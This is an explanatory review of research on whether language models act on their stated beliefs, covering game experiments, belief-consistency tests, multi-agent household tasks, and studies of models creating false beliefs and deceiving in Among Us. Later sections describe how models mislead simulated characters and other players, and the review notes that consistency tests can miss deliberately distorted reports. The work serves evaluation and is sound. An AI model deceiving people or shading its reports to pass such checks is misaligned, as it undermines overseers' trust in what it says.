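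People are less consistent in some other games. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had people play 14 games once each, with three moves available to each player. The players made the best response to their own forecasts about 52 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Their forecasts also reflected deeper strategic thinking than their moves did, as if they forecast like level-2 players and moved like level-1 players. In an earlier version of the paper, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2004) allowed for random mistakes in both forecasts and moves, and still rejected the hypothesis that the two were consistent.

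In *Equilibrium play and best response to stated beliefs*, Rey-Biel ran a similar experiment and found that clearly more of the moves fit the players' forecasts. The games may have been easier, since one player's gain was the other's loss and all the payoffs were single-digit numbers. Because the rate at which people act on their forecasts differs between experiments, a fair comparison needs people and language models to play the same game.

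The evidence is mixed on whether asking people for forecasts changes how they play. Nyarko and Schotter ran a version without forecasts and found little sign that asking had drawn the students' attention to their beliefs. *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs* (Rutström and Wilcox, 2008) reports an effect in a repeated game of matching pennies with unequal payoffs, but only for the player whose possible payoffs differed greatly.

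A best-response rate counts every mistake equally, although some lose much more utility than others. An aisle robot that waits when it believes *p* is 0.32 gives up an expected 0.4 points, while one that waits when it believes *p* is 0.05 gives up 8.5. An agent's belief-action gap is the expected utility it loses by not taking the best action under its own belief. Regret is the utility it loses compared with the action that was in fact best. A robot that believes *p* is 0.1 and goes has a belief-action gap of zero, but if the other robot in fact always goes, the first robot's regret is 20 points per meeting.

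### Predicting an opponent and responding to it

In tests of theory of mind, the subject usually has to predict what another person will do. Riemer and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for people because we can assume that they act on such predictions, but that we can't assume this of language models. The experiments above suggest that people act on their predictions only part of the time, so people and language models may differ only in degree.

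Riemer and colleagues therefore measure literal and functional theory of mind separately. For the first, they score an agent's predictions by their distance from the others' actual actions. For the second, they score the agent's own actions by regret over *T* rounds:

Regret = Σ (*r\**ₜ − *r*ₜ)

Here *r*ₜ is the agent's reward in round *t*, and *r\**ₜ is the reward the best possible policy would earn in that round against the same partner. By this measure, even a robot that keeps only running averages of its own results can have functional theory of mind.

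In their simplest experiment, language models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that never changed its move, as their simple learner had. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so an agent that plays at random has a regret of 1 per round. Riemer and colleagues recorded three things:

- the percentage of the opponent's moves that the model predicted correctly
- the model's actual regret per round
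- the regret per round of an imaginary player who always makes the best response to the model's predictions

We can estimate the imaginary player's regret from the percentage. Suppose the opponent always plays rock. A player who expects paper will choose scissors and lose, 2 points worse than winning. A player who expects scissors will choose rock and tie, 1 point worse than winning. If both errors are equally common, the player loses an average of 1.5 points per wrong prediction. A model that is wrong 3.3 percent of the time would therefore have a regret of about 0.05 if it followed its predictions.

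| Model | Moves predicted correctly | Regret if it followed its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| Llama 3 70B | 72.4% | 0.414 | 0.444 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 91.1% | 0.133 | 0.181 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

Llama 2 played hardly better than chance, although it nearly always predicted its opponent's next action correctly. Mixtral did better, averaging about 0.46 points per round, but it would have averaged 0.95 if it had acted on its own predictions. The rows for these two models aren't strictly comparable with the others, because Riemer and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama 2 and Mixtral gave to each possible next word, whereas the other models wrote out answers.

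That difference in method can change whether Mixtral appears to act worse or better than its predictions. To get the predictions, Riemer and colleagues showed it a list of sentences recording the earlier rounds, followed by an unfinished sentence about the opponent's next move. After dozens of rounds with the same move, a model could complete that sentence just by repeating the pattern in the text. Mixtral acted much worse than these predictions. When they instead asked Mixtral a question about the next move, its accuracy fell to 59.6 percent. When they also told it to think step by step, its accuracy was 33.5 percent, about what guessing would give. With step-by-step thinking, its actual regret was 0.648, lower than the 0.998 that following its predictions would have produced.

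Riemer and colleagues have stronger evidence from experiments in which they put the prediction into the prompt before the model chose. In one version, 92 percent of Mixtral's predictions were correct. Following them would have given it a regret of 0.119 per round, but its actual regret was 0.643. They also told Llama 3 what the opponent was about to do, so it had nothing to predict. Its regret was still 0.238, or 0.153 when they also told it to maximize its points.

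Llama 3 seems to have made little use of the payoff table. When Riemer and colleagues removed the table, its regret fell to 0.103. When they kept the table but removed the record of earlier rounds, its regret rose to 1.275, which is worse than random play. The model probably chose moves that had scored well in earlier rounds, rather than working out the best response to the move it had been told about.

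Mistral Large 2 came close to acting on its predictions in rock-paper-scissors but not in the battle of the sexes. In that game, if both players choose the same option, the one who prefers it gets 10 and the other gets 7. Otherwise, both get nothing. Against a partner that never changed its choice, Mistral correctly predicted 93.5 percent of the partner's choices. Following these predictions would have given it a regret of 0.575 per round, but its actual regret was 1.955. Generosity can't explain this, since a mismatch hurts both players. The model may have kept choosing its preferred option to try to get the partner to switch.

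The DeepSeek model, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, had the opposite pattern. It played about as well as the simple learner that stores values for its moves, yet correctly predicted fewer than two-thirds of the opponent's moves. Riemer and colleagues wonder whether training a model to reason can damage its ability to predict. Another possibility is that the model played well by repeating whatever had won, and made errors only when asked for a prediction.

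The same model did badly against an opponent that always played the move that would have beaten the model's previous move. It correctly predicted 38.6 percent of the opponent's moves. Its regret was 0.906, about the same as the 0.921 it would have had by following its predictions, so it first needed better predictions.

These models had all come out by early 2025 and are well behind those in use in 2026. In Wang and colleagues' 2026 study, GPT 5.1 and two Gemini 2.5 models beat simple pattern-following opponents more often than people did. Most recent models can therefore probably beat an opponent that always plays rock. But Wang and colleagues inferred the models' expectations from their moves, so the results don't show whether those moves would fit the predictions a model gives when asked.

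Riemer and colleagues also consider the objection that literal theory of mind is enough when a person makes the decision and the model only supplies insight. They accept this for some uses, but point out that people often also want the model to recommend an action, and that how well a model predicts is a poor guide to whether it is ready to act on its own.

### Testing consistency without knowing what the agent wants

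To calculate regret, the examiner has to assume that the model wants the points. Yamin and colleagues devised two tests that don't assume any particular utilities. They assume only that the agent is roughly rational, in the sense that it sets the probability *q*(*a*) of each action so as to maximize:

Σ *q*(*a*) × EU(*a*) − C(*q*)

C is a penalty that depends only on the probabilities. If C is zero, the agent is a strict best responder, and a suitable choice of C gives the softmax rule. The formula therefore covers many agents that make mistakes or choose partly at random.

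The independence test checks whether the agent's action carries any information about the outcome beyond what is in its reported belief. If an agent holds the same belief in two meetings, its expected utilities are the same in both, whatever its utilities are, so it goes with the same probability in both. If it goes in one and waits in the other, the difference must be due to chance and so carries no information about the other robot.

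For example, take 100 meetings in which the aisle robot reports that *p* is 0.3 and the other robot goes 30 times:

| This robot's action | Meetings | Times the other went | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Wait | 40 | 24 | 60% |

If the robot had known nothing beyond its reported 0.3, the other robot should have gone in about 30 percent of the meetings in each row. The robot evidently distinguished safe meetings from dangerous ones but reported 0.3 for both. A calibration check wouldn't detect this, because the other robot did go 30 percent of the time overall. The robot also decided well, averaging 4.2 points per meeting. It would have gone every time and averaged 1 if it had acted on its report. An agent that fails the independence test can therefore still make good decisions, but its reported belief isn't a full account of what it acts on.

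The monotonicity test checks whether the agent's choices change with the probability it reports for an event. The test compares actions by their utility if the event happens minus their utility if it doesn't. In the aisle, where the event is that the other robot goes, this difference is −20 − 10 = −30 for going and 0 for waiting. As the reported probability rises, the agent should shift towards actions with a higher difference, so the aisle robot should go less often.

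Yamin and colleagues don't know the agent's utilities, so they check whether any set of utility differences would make its choices shift in this way. If none would, the agent fails. A robot passes if it goes 95 percent of the time when it reports a collision probability of 0.1, 70 percent at 0.3 and 20 percent at 0.5, but fails if those rates are 60, 90 and 20 percent. However, a robot that goes more often as it becomes surer of a collision also passes, because its choices fit an agent that wants collisions. An examiner who knows what the agent is supposed to want should rule this out by specifying in advance which direction its choices should shift.

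Each test catches agents that the other would miss. An agent that reports random numbers and acts at random passes the independence test, because neither its reports nor its actions carry any information. But it fails the other test, because its choices don't shift with its reports. Yamin and colleagues proved that an agent satisfies both conditions if and only if some roughly rational agent with the reported beliefs would behave the same way.

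They applied the tests to medical diagnosis, where the model was uncertain about whether a patient had a condition, not about what another agent would do. The four tasks concerned structural heart disease, diabetes, and babies or children with fever or crying. For 200 cases in each task, they asked models for the probability of the condition and, separately, for a decision. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out, or decline to decide. They repeated each case five times.

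All 16 combinations of model and task failed the independence test. To see how much this mattered, Yamin and colleagues trained a program to predict the true diagnosis from the model's reported probability alone, then from the probability and the model's decision together. The table gives the average reduction in squared error from including the decision, and the average margin on the monotonicity test. The margin is above zero if the choices shift at every step and below zero if no set of utilities can explain them.

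| Model | Error reduction from including the decision | Monotonicity margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 0.112 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.052 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.074 |

Most of these discrepancies are much smaller than the one in the aisle example, where including the robot's action would reduce the squared error by 29 percent. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models, which is true on average but depends on the task. Including the decision clearly improved the predictions in eight of the 16 combinations, and four of those eight involved heart disease. For heart disease, the error fell by 10 percent for GPT-5 with high reasoning and by 22 percent for DeepSeek R1.

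The models did better on monotonicity. Nine of the 16 combinations had a margin clearly above zero, six were compatible with zero, and one, Llama 4 Scout on the fever task, had a slight but clear violation. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities were coherent with each other. In the aisle, for instance, the probability that the other robot will go should equal the average of its probabilities of going if assertive and if cautious, weighted by how likely each type is. The models often broke this rule, and those that did well on the decision tests weren't necessarily more coherent.

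The tests' main weakness is that, because they leave the utilities open, they can miss a steady distortion in what an agent reports, including a deliberate one. Suppose a robot reports double the probability of a collision that it really expects, such as 0.6 when it expects 0.3. Its reports still contain all its information, and it still goes less often as they rise, so it passes both tests. Its willingness to go when it reports 0.6 looks like indifference to collisions.

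Yamin and colleagues have to assume that the agent's utility depends only on its action and the outcome. Suppose a robot gives way to red robots out of courtesy, and red robots happen to go more often. Its waiting then carries information about the other robot, so it fails the independence test even if it has never noticed that red robots go more often. But without this assumption, an examiner could attribute any behavior to the agent's preferences.

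Testing an agent also requires two precautions that medical diagnosis doesn't, because a patient's illness doesn't depend on the doctor's decision. Another agent may react to what it sees the tested agent do, or it may be a near-copy that tends to make the same choice. In either case, the two agents' actions can be correlated even if the tested agent reports everything it knows. The safest opponent for the independence test is therefore a scripted one that can't see the tested agent's choice before making its own.

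### Updating beliefs and betting on them

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested how models update their beliefs and whether they act on them. They gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, some of a patient's measurements and recorded each model's probability that the patient had diabetes. They then revealed the remaining measurements and recorded the probability again. To calculate the correct update with Bayes's rule, they also asked each model how likely the new measurements would be if the patient had diabetes and if the patient didn't.

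The models' new probabilities were often far from the calculated ones. The mean squared difference ranged from 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A constant difference of about 0.24 between the two probabilities would give the first figure, and a constant difference of 0.5 would give the second.

Some of this inconsistency might come from poor estimates of how likely a whole set of measurements would be, which is hard to judge. But for every model except GPT-4o, the calculated probability predicted the true diagnosis better than the one the model gave directly. Even the probability from before the new measurements did better. These models had relevant information that they failed to combine properly when they updated.

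To test whether models act on their beliefs, Pal and colleagues took questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus. They measured how likely each model thought an event was. Then they told the model the market's probability and asked it to bet, with instructions to follow its own beliefs and maximize a stated utility function. The model should bet that the event will happen if its own probability is higher than the market's, and bet against it if its probability is lower.

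The right size of the bet depends on the utility function. Suppose a model assigns an event a probability of 0.6 and the market price implies 0.5. If utility equals money, the model should bet everything it has. If utility is the logarithm of money, which makes large losses especially bad, it should bet a fifth of what it has.

At least with logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the right amount, on average, than if they had never bet. This could just mean that they are bad at working out amounts, so Pal and colleagues also looked at which side each model chose. No model chose the side that fitted its belief in more than 79 percent of cases, and the GPT models chose the opposite side more often than not. The models tended to choose the same side under both utility functions, so their bets weren't random. Most also bet correctly in artificial cases such as a fair coin toss.

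The models may have learned something from the market's probability, which they hadn't seen when they stated their beliefs, but this can't easily explain bets on the wrong side. A model that starts at 0.8 and moves part of the way towards a market probability of 0.6 should still bet on the event. Only a model that fully adopts the market's probability has no reason to prefer either side.

Confusion about the task may explain more of the mismatch between a model's beliefs and its bets. A model that thinks an event has a probability of 0.6 should bet against it when the market price implies 0.7, because the odds are better on that side. A model that bets on whichever outcome it considers more likely will wrongly bet on the event, even though its bet depends on its belief.

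Pal and colleagues also challenged models' answers, for instance by saying that an answer was incorrect. A model that acts on its confidence should keep an answer more often when it is more confident in it. The researchers scored this from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the model always kept its answers more often as its confidence rose. GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44.

The score could depend heavily on how Pal and colleagues measured confidence. On a set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 when they measured confidence by the probabilities it gave to possible answers, and 0.64 when they measured it by how often the model repeated an answer. Examiners who each used only one of these measures would therefore reach opposite conclusions. A model's consistency also cannot be predicted from its accuracy or calibration, since Pal and colleagues found that better-calibrated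 models were sometimes less consistent.

### Agents that play a role

Researchers who use language models to simulate people need the simulated people to behave as the model predicts. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the trust game. The first player has $10 and sends any amount of it to a second player. The amount triples on the way, and the second player decides how much to return. Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of Llama 3.1 played the first player as 50 invented characters, each with traits including age, education and political views.

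They also asked each model how such traits affect trust or the amount sent, and compared the expected order of the groups with the order in the simulated games. A correlation of 1 means the two orders were identical, and −1 means one was the reverse of the other. When they asked Llama 3.1 70B about age, the correlation was −1 for a question about trust in general, 0.8 when they described the game first, and 1 when they asked for dollar amounts. The model's simulated behavior was the same in all three comparisons, so the difference came entirely from the question. But each age group had so few characters that the groups' order in the games may have been partly due to chance.

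Putting a model's own stated beliefs into its instructions raised the typical correlation across all the traits from 0.5 to 0.8 for the larger Llama model and from 0.4 to 1 for the smaller one, but lowered it from 0.4 to about 0 for Gemma. When Mannekote and colleagues instead supplied slightly altered beliefs, all three models followed them poorly, with correlations of 0.3 or less. An agent may therefore not act on a belief given in its instructions, much as Llama 3 didn't reliably respond to the announced move in rock-paper-scissors.

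In another experiment, each model forecast how much its character would send over up to six rounds, against a second player who always returned $1, $3 or $5 if they had it. The forecasts mostly got worse for rounds further ahead. These forecasts are beliefs about the agent's own future actions, not the other player's, so a model could forecast its character badly and still respond well to whatever it expects the other player to do.

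### When a consistent agent looks inconsistent

An agent may act on its beliefs and still fail these tests because the examiner measured the belief badly, misjudged what the agent wants, or mistook random variation for a lack of connection between belief and action. A single best-response rate can't distinguish between these explanations. The table gives the percentage of meetings in which each of three aisle robots goes. Each robot reports five different beliefs equally often.

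| Reported chance that the other goes | Treats a collision as −50 | Chooses noisily | Always goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 68 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 59 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 52 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 46 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
| **Best responses under the stated points** | **60** | **60** | **60** |

The robot that treats a collision as −50 acts perfectly on its beliefs, but its switching point is 1/6 instead of 1/3. The noisy robot follows the softmax rule with β = 0.09, so its beliefs affect its choices only weakly. The last robot's beliefs appear to have no effect on its choices. All three make the best response 60 percent of the time, so they can be told apart only by how their choices change from row to row.

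Agents with different beliefs can act the same way because they want different things. Charles Manski illustrated this in 2002 with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other player refuses. A generous offer may come from somebody who likes fairness or from a selfish player who expects a low offer to be refused. An examiner who sees only the offers can't tell which, and even knowing the player's stated belief isn't enough unless the examiner sees several choices under different beliefs or payoffs. For instance, the robot that always goes may not mind collisions. That explanation becomes hard to defend if it still goes when a collision loses the robot 1,000 points and it reports that one is nearly certain.

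Random variation in the reports can cause a failure too, even if the choices aren't noisy. Suppose a robot expects 0.3 every time and always goes, but half its reports are 0.2 and half are 0.4. It will seem to act against its belief in half its meetings. Such variation can also make an honest agent fail the independence test, because its action gives information about its real expectation that the inaccurate report doesn't. If the discrepancy shrinks when the examiner averages more answers, noise in the reports caused at least part of it.

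Averaging won't help if an agent's reports are unrelated to what it expects. A robot like that could go equally often whatever it reports, and so look like one that ignores the other robot. But if it acts on a real expectation, it will still tend to go when the other robot waits and wait when the other goes. The independence test can detect this, provided that the other robot's choice doesn't depend on this robot's.

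## Testing belief use when agents hold private information

In rock-paper-scissors, both players know the rules and the payoffs, and an agent can act on its belief about the other player only by choosing a move. Agents that share a workplace usually know different things, so they also have to decide what to tell and to whom. Rivals have to decide which beliefs they want each other to keep.

Suppose robot A knows that the aisle has reopened, but robot B missed the notice and still believes it is closed. As before, B goes with probability 0.9 if it believes the aisle is open and 0.05 if it believes the aisle is closed. If the robots are rivals, A should keep quiet and go, which earns it 8.5 points on average. If it told B, B would probably go, and A would have to wait and get 0. Now suppose B has the same false belief, but the robots share their points and B's delivery is worth 40. A should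 tell B and wait, which earns the team 36 on average, compared with 7.5 if A keeps quiet and goes.

The choice is harder when messages are limited. Suppose A can send only one message, and robots B and C would each gain 10 from learning that the aisle is open. If A thinks there is a 0.9 probability that B already knows and a 0.3 probability that C does, a message to B is worth 1 on average and a message to C is worth 7. An agent that assumes its partners know everything it knows will message neither robot.

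### Household tasks with secrets

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 300 tasks that require such decisions. In most of them, two or three agents run by language models move objects and open or close furniture in a simulated house. All the agents get the same general instruction, such as to prepare the house for an inspection. Each agent also gets private facts, called secrets, such as which cabinet an object belongs on or which room the agent may not enter. The secrets never explain how to coordinate. Every task limits the number of messages, and 57 percent of the tasks also restrict who can message whom. Half the tasks are purely cooperative, and in the other half agents also have private objectives.

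The formal goals use a knowledge operator, K, where K_B(*f*) means that agent B knows fact *f*, either from observing it or from being told. The operators can be nested, like the beliefs about beliefs discussed earlier. If *f* is "the aisle is open", K_A(K_B(*f*)) means that A knows that B knows the aisle is open. A task's depth is the number of nested operators in its goal. There are 112 tasks at depth 1, 79 at depth 2 and 109 at depth 3. Juneja and colleagues checked 50 tasks by hand and judged the depth correct in 49.

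An agent might fail such a task for reasons unrelated to its use of beliefs, such as being unable to find the fridge. Juneja and colleagues therefore run each candidate task with a control in which every agent sees all the secrets, and they reject the task if the agents still fail. When they left out this step, 51 percent of the generated tasks were unsolvable even with full information.

In the test, the secrets are private again, and the agents get twice as many turns and messages as in the control run. Each run produces two scores. For the functional score, the task is completed if all the physical goals are met at the end. The literal score is based on questions after the run about what another agent knows, such as what state that agent thinks the fridge is in.

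Juneja and colleagues divided the tasks into a standard split and a hard split and ran seven models three times on each task. On the hard split, no model completed any task in all three runs, although the models averaged 45.0 percent on the belief questions. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often state what their partners know but can't reliably use it. The table gives the percentage of individual runs that succeeded.

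| Model | Standard: tasks completed | Standard: belief questions | Hard: tasks completed | Hard: belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5* | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini* | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2* | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |

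\* Some runs are missing, and Juneja and colleagues counted them as failures.

### How much the zero shows

The comparison between 0.0 and 45.0 percent mixes results from all three runs with single-run averages. In single runs, the models on average completed 5.2 percent of the hard tasks and answered 45.0 percent of the belief questions correctly. When both require success in all three runs, the figures are 0.0 and 16.4 percent. The gap is large either way, but the zero adds little to the single-run figure, because an agent that completes a task one time in twenty will do so three times in a row only once in 8,000 attempts.

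The few successes also look like luck. The reported percentages fit 40 tasks in each split, which would mean 44 completions in 840 hard runs. A model completed the same hard task twice in only two cases, about as many as one would expect if every model had a 5 percent chance on every task.

A more serious problem is how Juneja and colleagues selected the tasks. A coding agent wrote them after seeing example tasks. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek-v3.2 had failed 80 percent of the examples for the standard split and 90 percent for the hard split. The pipeline also accepted a task only if a target model failed it when the secrets were private and passed it when they were revealed. The low completion rates are therefore partly a result of this selection, whereas nobody selected tasks for wrong answers to the belief questions.

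Results on the standard split suggest that this matters. The four models with complete runs averaged 28 percent on task completion and 27 percent on the belief questions, so there was no overall gap. Both Gemini models scored higher on completion than on the questions. On the hard split, the four models' average completion rate fell to 5 percent, but their average score on the questions rose to 51 percent. The belief questions were apparently easier on that split, which also widened the gap.

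Selection doesn't fully explain the poor results, however. GPT-5.4's failures helped guide the search and those of the Gemini models and o3 didn't, yet all of these models did about equally badly on the hard tasks. EnactToM is good evidence that on some tasks many models can answer questions about their partners and still fail to coordinate, though it can't show how common such tasks are.

The control run shows that at least one model could do the physical work with full information, but not that each of the seven could. A weaker model may have failed because it navigates badly, and Juneja and colleagues say future work should better separate the causes of failure.

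### Five ways to fail

Juneja and colleagues read through 40 failed runs and attributed 37 of them to breakdowns in coordinating what the agents knew. They describe five kinds:

- An agent keeps an important fact to itself until a partner has acted on a wrong guess.
- An agent does its part but never tells the partner who needs to know that it is done.
- An agent with a private objective damages the shared plan, or reveals the objective so early that others can block it.
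- An agent spends scarce messages on the wrong partner or on something unimportant.
- An agent asks a partner to do something the partner can't do, such as act in a room it may not enter.

In one run, an agent shared what it knew too late. Three agents had to put a picture frame on kitchen cabinet 43. Agent 0 knew which cabinet it was but couldn't enter the kitchen. Agent 1 knew where the frame was but not where it should go. Agent 0 spent the first turns searching and walking around without sending a message. On turn 5, agent 1 guessed cabinet 40 and told agent 2 to put the frame there, which agent 2 did on turn 10. Agent 0 didn't name the right cabinet until turn 16, when agent 2 had no messages left and the run was ending. Agent 0 apparently didn't consider that its partners didn't know the right cabinet and would guess.

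Some of the other examples are less convincing. In one, an agent opened a fridge and never mentioned it. This silence can't have caused the failure by itself, because the score counts only physical goals and the fridge was open. In another, an agent said it would close a fridge the team needed open, then did so. Its private objective required the fridge to be closed, so it may have been following instructions rather than misjudging its partners. The share of failures that come from poor use of beliefs may therefore be lower than 37 in 40.

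### Changing beliefs by acting

EnactToM's operator covers what agents know and don't know, but not what they wrongly believe. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested whether models can give others true or false beliefs without saying anything to persuade them. They reversed the Sally-Anne story, so that the model has to arrange for Sally not to see the object being moved.

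One goal is for Olivia to believe the laptop is in the break room when it is actually in reception and she is in the cafeteria. The model can bring Olivia and the laptop into the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. Characters go where the model sends them, see everything that happens in their room, and never guess about what they haven't seen.

Some goals concern beliefs about beliefs, and a task can combine up to three goals. Slater and colleagues set each of 120 combinations in five places, including a hospital and a wedding reception, which made 600 tasks. They gave these to six models and to 40 people, who did 15 tasks each. The people dragged characters and objects around a picture, because participants in a pilot had done badly with text alone. The researchers excluded anyone who couldn't pass two simple practice tasks.

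The table gives success rates calculated from the counts and differences that Slater and colleagues report.

| Player | True beliefs only | At least one false belief |
|---|---|---|
| People | 89% | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | 0.2% |

GPT-5 was the only model to outperform the human participants, and it did so only when the task included a false belief. It was also less consistent across settings than they were. The comparison is limited because the participants used a different interface, had one attempt at each task and were paid about £9 an hour regardless of their score.

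The two Haiku models did about as well as people when every belief had to be true, but almost never managed to create a false one. A player can often create true beliefs by keeping everyone together and acting in front of them, without considering what each character knows. Slater and colleagues argue that even this requires some thought about others, because the character has to see the relevant event. To create a false belief, however, the player has to keep track of who sees what.

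All the models were better at creating true beliefs than false ones, which Slater and colleagues call a positive signal for alignment. This is limited reassurance, because the difference may disappear as models improve. It was only 8 points for GPT-5, compared with 86 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model less than a year older. The study also measured whether models *can* mislead when told to, and Slater and colleagues say it gives no evidence about when a model would choose to.

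Each task also had a question version, in which the model read a story where the goal had already been achieved and answered questions about who believed what. On the tasks with false beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 84 percent of the question versions but only 34 percent of the action versions. Sonnet and Opus had similar gaps. GPT-5 had no such gap, passing 77 percent of the question versions and 80 percent of the action versions. It also passed the action version of 74 of the 102 tasks where it got a question wrong. A model can therefore bring about beliefs that it fails to describe correctly, at least in a world this simple, where nobody refuses to move or becomes suspicious.

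### Winning without deceiving

When agents compete, how often they win is an unreliable measure of how well they deceive. In the game Among Us, most players are crewmates with tasks to finish, and one or two are secretly impostors who try to kill the crewmates without being identified. When somebody finds a body or calls a meeting, the players discuss what they saw and vote on whom to eject. An impostor can win without deceiving anyone in discussion, by hiding until time runs out, and crewmates can eject the right player by luck.

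*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) measured beliefs directly in AmongUs-X, a text version of the game Among Us. The study covers 21 models from seven families and 8,718 games. In 1,920 of these games, one model played every character, and in the rest two different models opposed each other. At each meeting, all the living players stated how likely each of the others was to be an impostor, once before anyone spoke and again after the discussion, just before the vote.

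Mirakhor calculated eight measures from these answers and the game's records, including how accurately players identify impostors, how far a speaker shifts the vote, and whether players' claims about where they were are true. The measure of deception is the average drop in crewmates' suspicion of an impostor *i*:

Deceptive efficacy = average over crewmates of [*b*_before(*i*) − *b*_after(*i*)]

Here *b*(*i*) is the probability a crewmate assigns to *i* being an impostor. If average suspicion falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the score is 0.1.

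When models played against themselves, all 21 had negative scores, from −0.005 to −0.167, so crewmates suspected the impostors more after discussion than before. The impostors still won 26 percent of the games. Their win rate depended heavily on the setup, at 6.5 percent with one impostor among five players and 54 percent with two among six.

Mirakhor then rated the models by their wins against other models. Crewmates' ratings correlated at 0.81 with their accuracy in identifying impostors. Impostors' ratings correlated at only 0.22 with deceptive efficacy, compared with 0.47 for a score that combines kills with survival. Two other standard ways of turning wins into ratings gave correlations of 0.19 and 0.17 with deceptive efficacy. Mirakhor concludes that any rating based only on wins and losses will miss deception.

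The data don't fully support that conclusion. With 20 models, a measured correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true one from about −0.25 to 0.6. In the games where models played against themselves, the correlation between impostors' wins and deceptive efficacy was 0.65, although Mirakhor describes the relationship as flat. The correlation may be higher in these games because a model that is bad at spotting impostors is also an easy opponent for itself. It falls below 0.2 when accuracy at spotting impostors is held constant. There is therefore still reason not to use win rates to measure deceptive efficacy, but the strength of the link remains uncertain. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports a related problem in Secret Mafia, another hidden-role game, where rankings can depend as much on withstanding opponents' errors as on strategy.

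The impostors' lies may have worked despite the negative scores. Suppose a witness's statement raises suspicion of an impostor from 0.3 to 0.4, but would have raised it to 0.6 if the impostor had said nothing. The lie worked, but the score is −0.1. AmongUs-X offers each impostor ready-made lies, rejects remarks that would give the impostor away, and can warn listeners when a claim is false. The results therefore apply to choosing and defending a lie under those conditions, not to inventing one.

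Deceptive efficacy also doesn't count anything an impostor achieves before the discussion, such as by pretending to do a task at a workstation. *Lies We Can See* (2026) argues that text-only tests exclude much of what counts as deception. It introduces a version of the game for models that process images, and a scheme for classifying misleading actions as well as lies.

### Newer evidence

Stronger models have come out since these experiments, so the scores don't show what the best systems can do now. Later work still finds a gap between stating beliefs and using them. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (October 2026) adds private information to household and calendar-scheduling tasks and tests six model configurations. On matched scheduling cases, Claude identified every agent's beliefs correctly but made the best plan given those beliefs only 67.9 percent of the time. Giving Qwen-27B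 the correct beliefs raised its success on household tasks from 55 to 75 percent. Poor inference seems to explain some of its failures, but a quarter of its attempts failed even with the right beliefs.

Nearly all this evidence comes from artificial settings. *ToMAS* (2026) points out that the experiments use abstract games, isolated questions or simulated households, and don't study the failures that researchers have recorded in multi-agent systems doing other work. Some of those failures may come from a badly designed protocol or a misused tool rather than from what one agent believes about another.

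### Designing a test

An examiner can avoid many of these problems by designing the test around a particular belief. In the steps below, robots A and B are a team, and B's delivery is worth 40. The examiner tests whether A tells B that the aisle is open.

1. **Make the right action depend on B's belief.** Write two versions that differ only in whether B received the notice, and give A evidence of which one it is in. Make a message cost something, so that A should send it only if B needs it. An agent that always sends the message, or never does, will then fail one version. Juneja and colleagues also had their task writer check whether the agents could reach the goal with all messages removed, since such a task wouldn't test communication.
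2. **Change what A wants.** Keep the facts the same but make B a rival, so that A should now stay silent. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) uses this design with two boxes, one of which holds a reward. An agent that knows which box it is must help a partner find the reward in one condition and keep the partner from it in the other.
3. **Rule out other causes of failure.** Run the *same* model with all the private facts revealed. If it still fails, the trouble may be navigation or the rules. Then keep the facts private but tell A what B believes. If A succeeds only with this help, it probably had trouble working out the belief.
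4. **Choose the tasks without looking at the results.** If the examiner keeps only tasks that some model failed, the success rate no longer describes ordinary tasks. The examiner should at least report results on an unselected set as well.
5. **Repeat every run.** Report both the average success rate and the share of tasks completed every time. An agent that succeeds in 80 percent of runs will complete three independent runs only 51 percent of the time, so the two figures answer different questions.
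6. **Score the report and the action on the same task.** Ask A what B believes in a copy of the conversation made just before A acts. A question at the end of the run, as in EnactToM, may catch a belief that A formed too late to use. Then count how often each combination occurs:

| | A acts correctly | A acts wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports B's belief correctly** | Consistent with using the belief | Possible failure to use the belief |
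| **A reports B's belief wrongly** | Luck, or a belief the question missed | Possible failure to form the belief |

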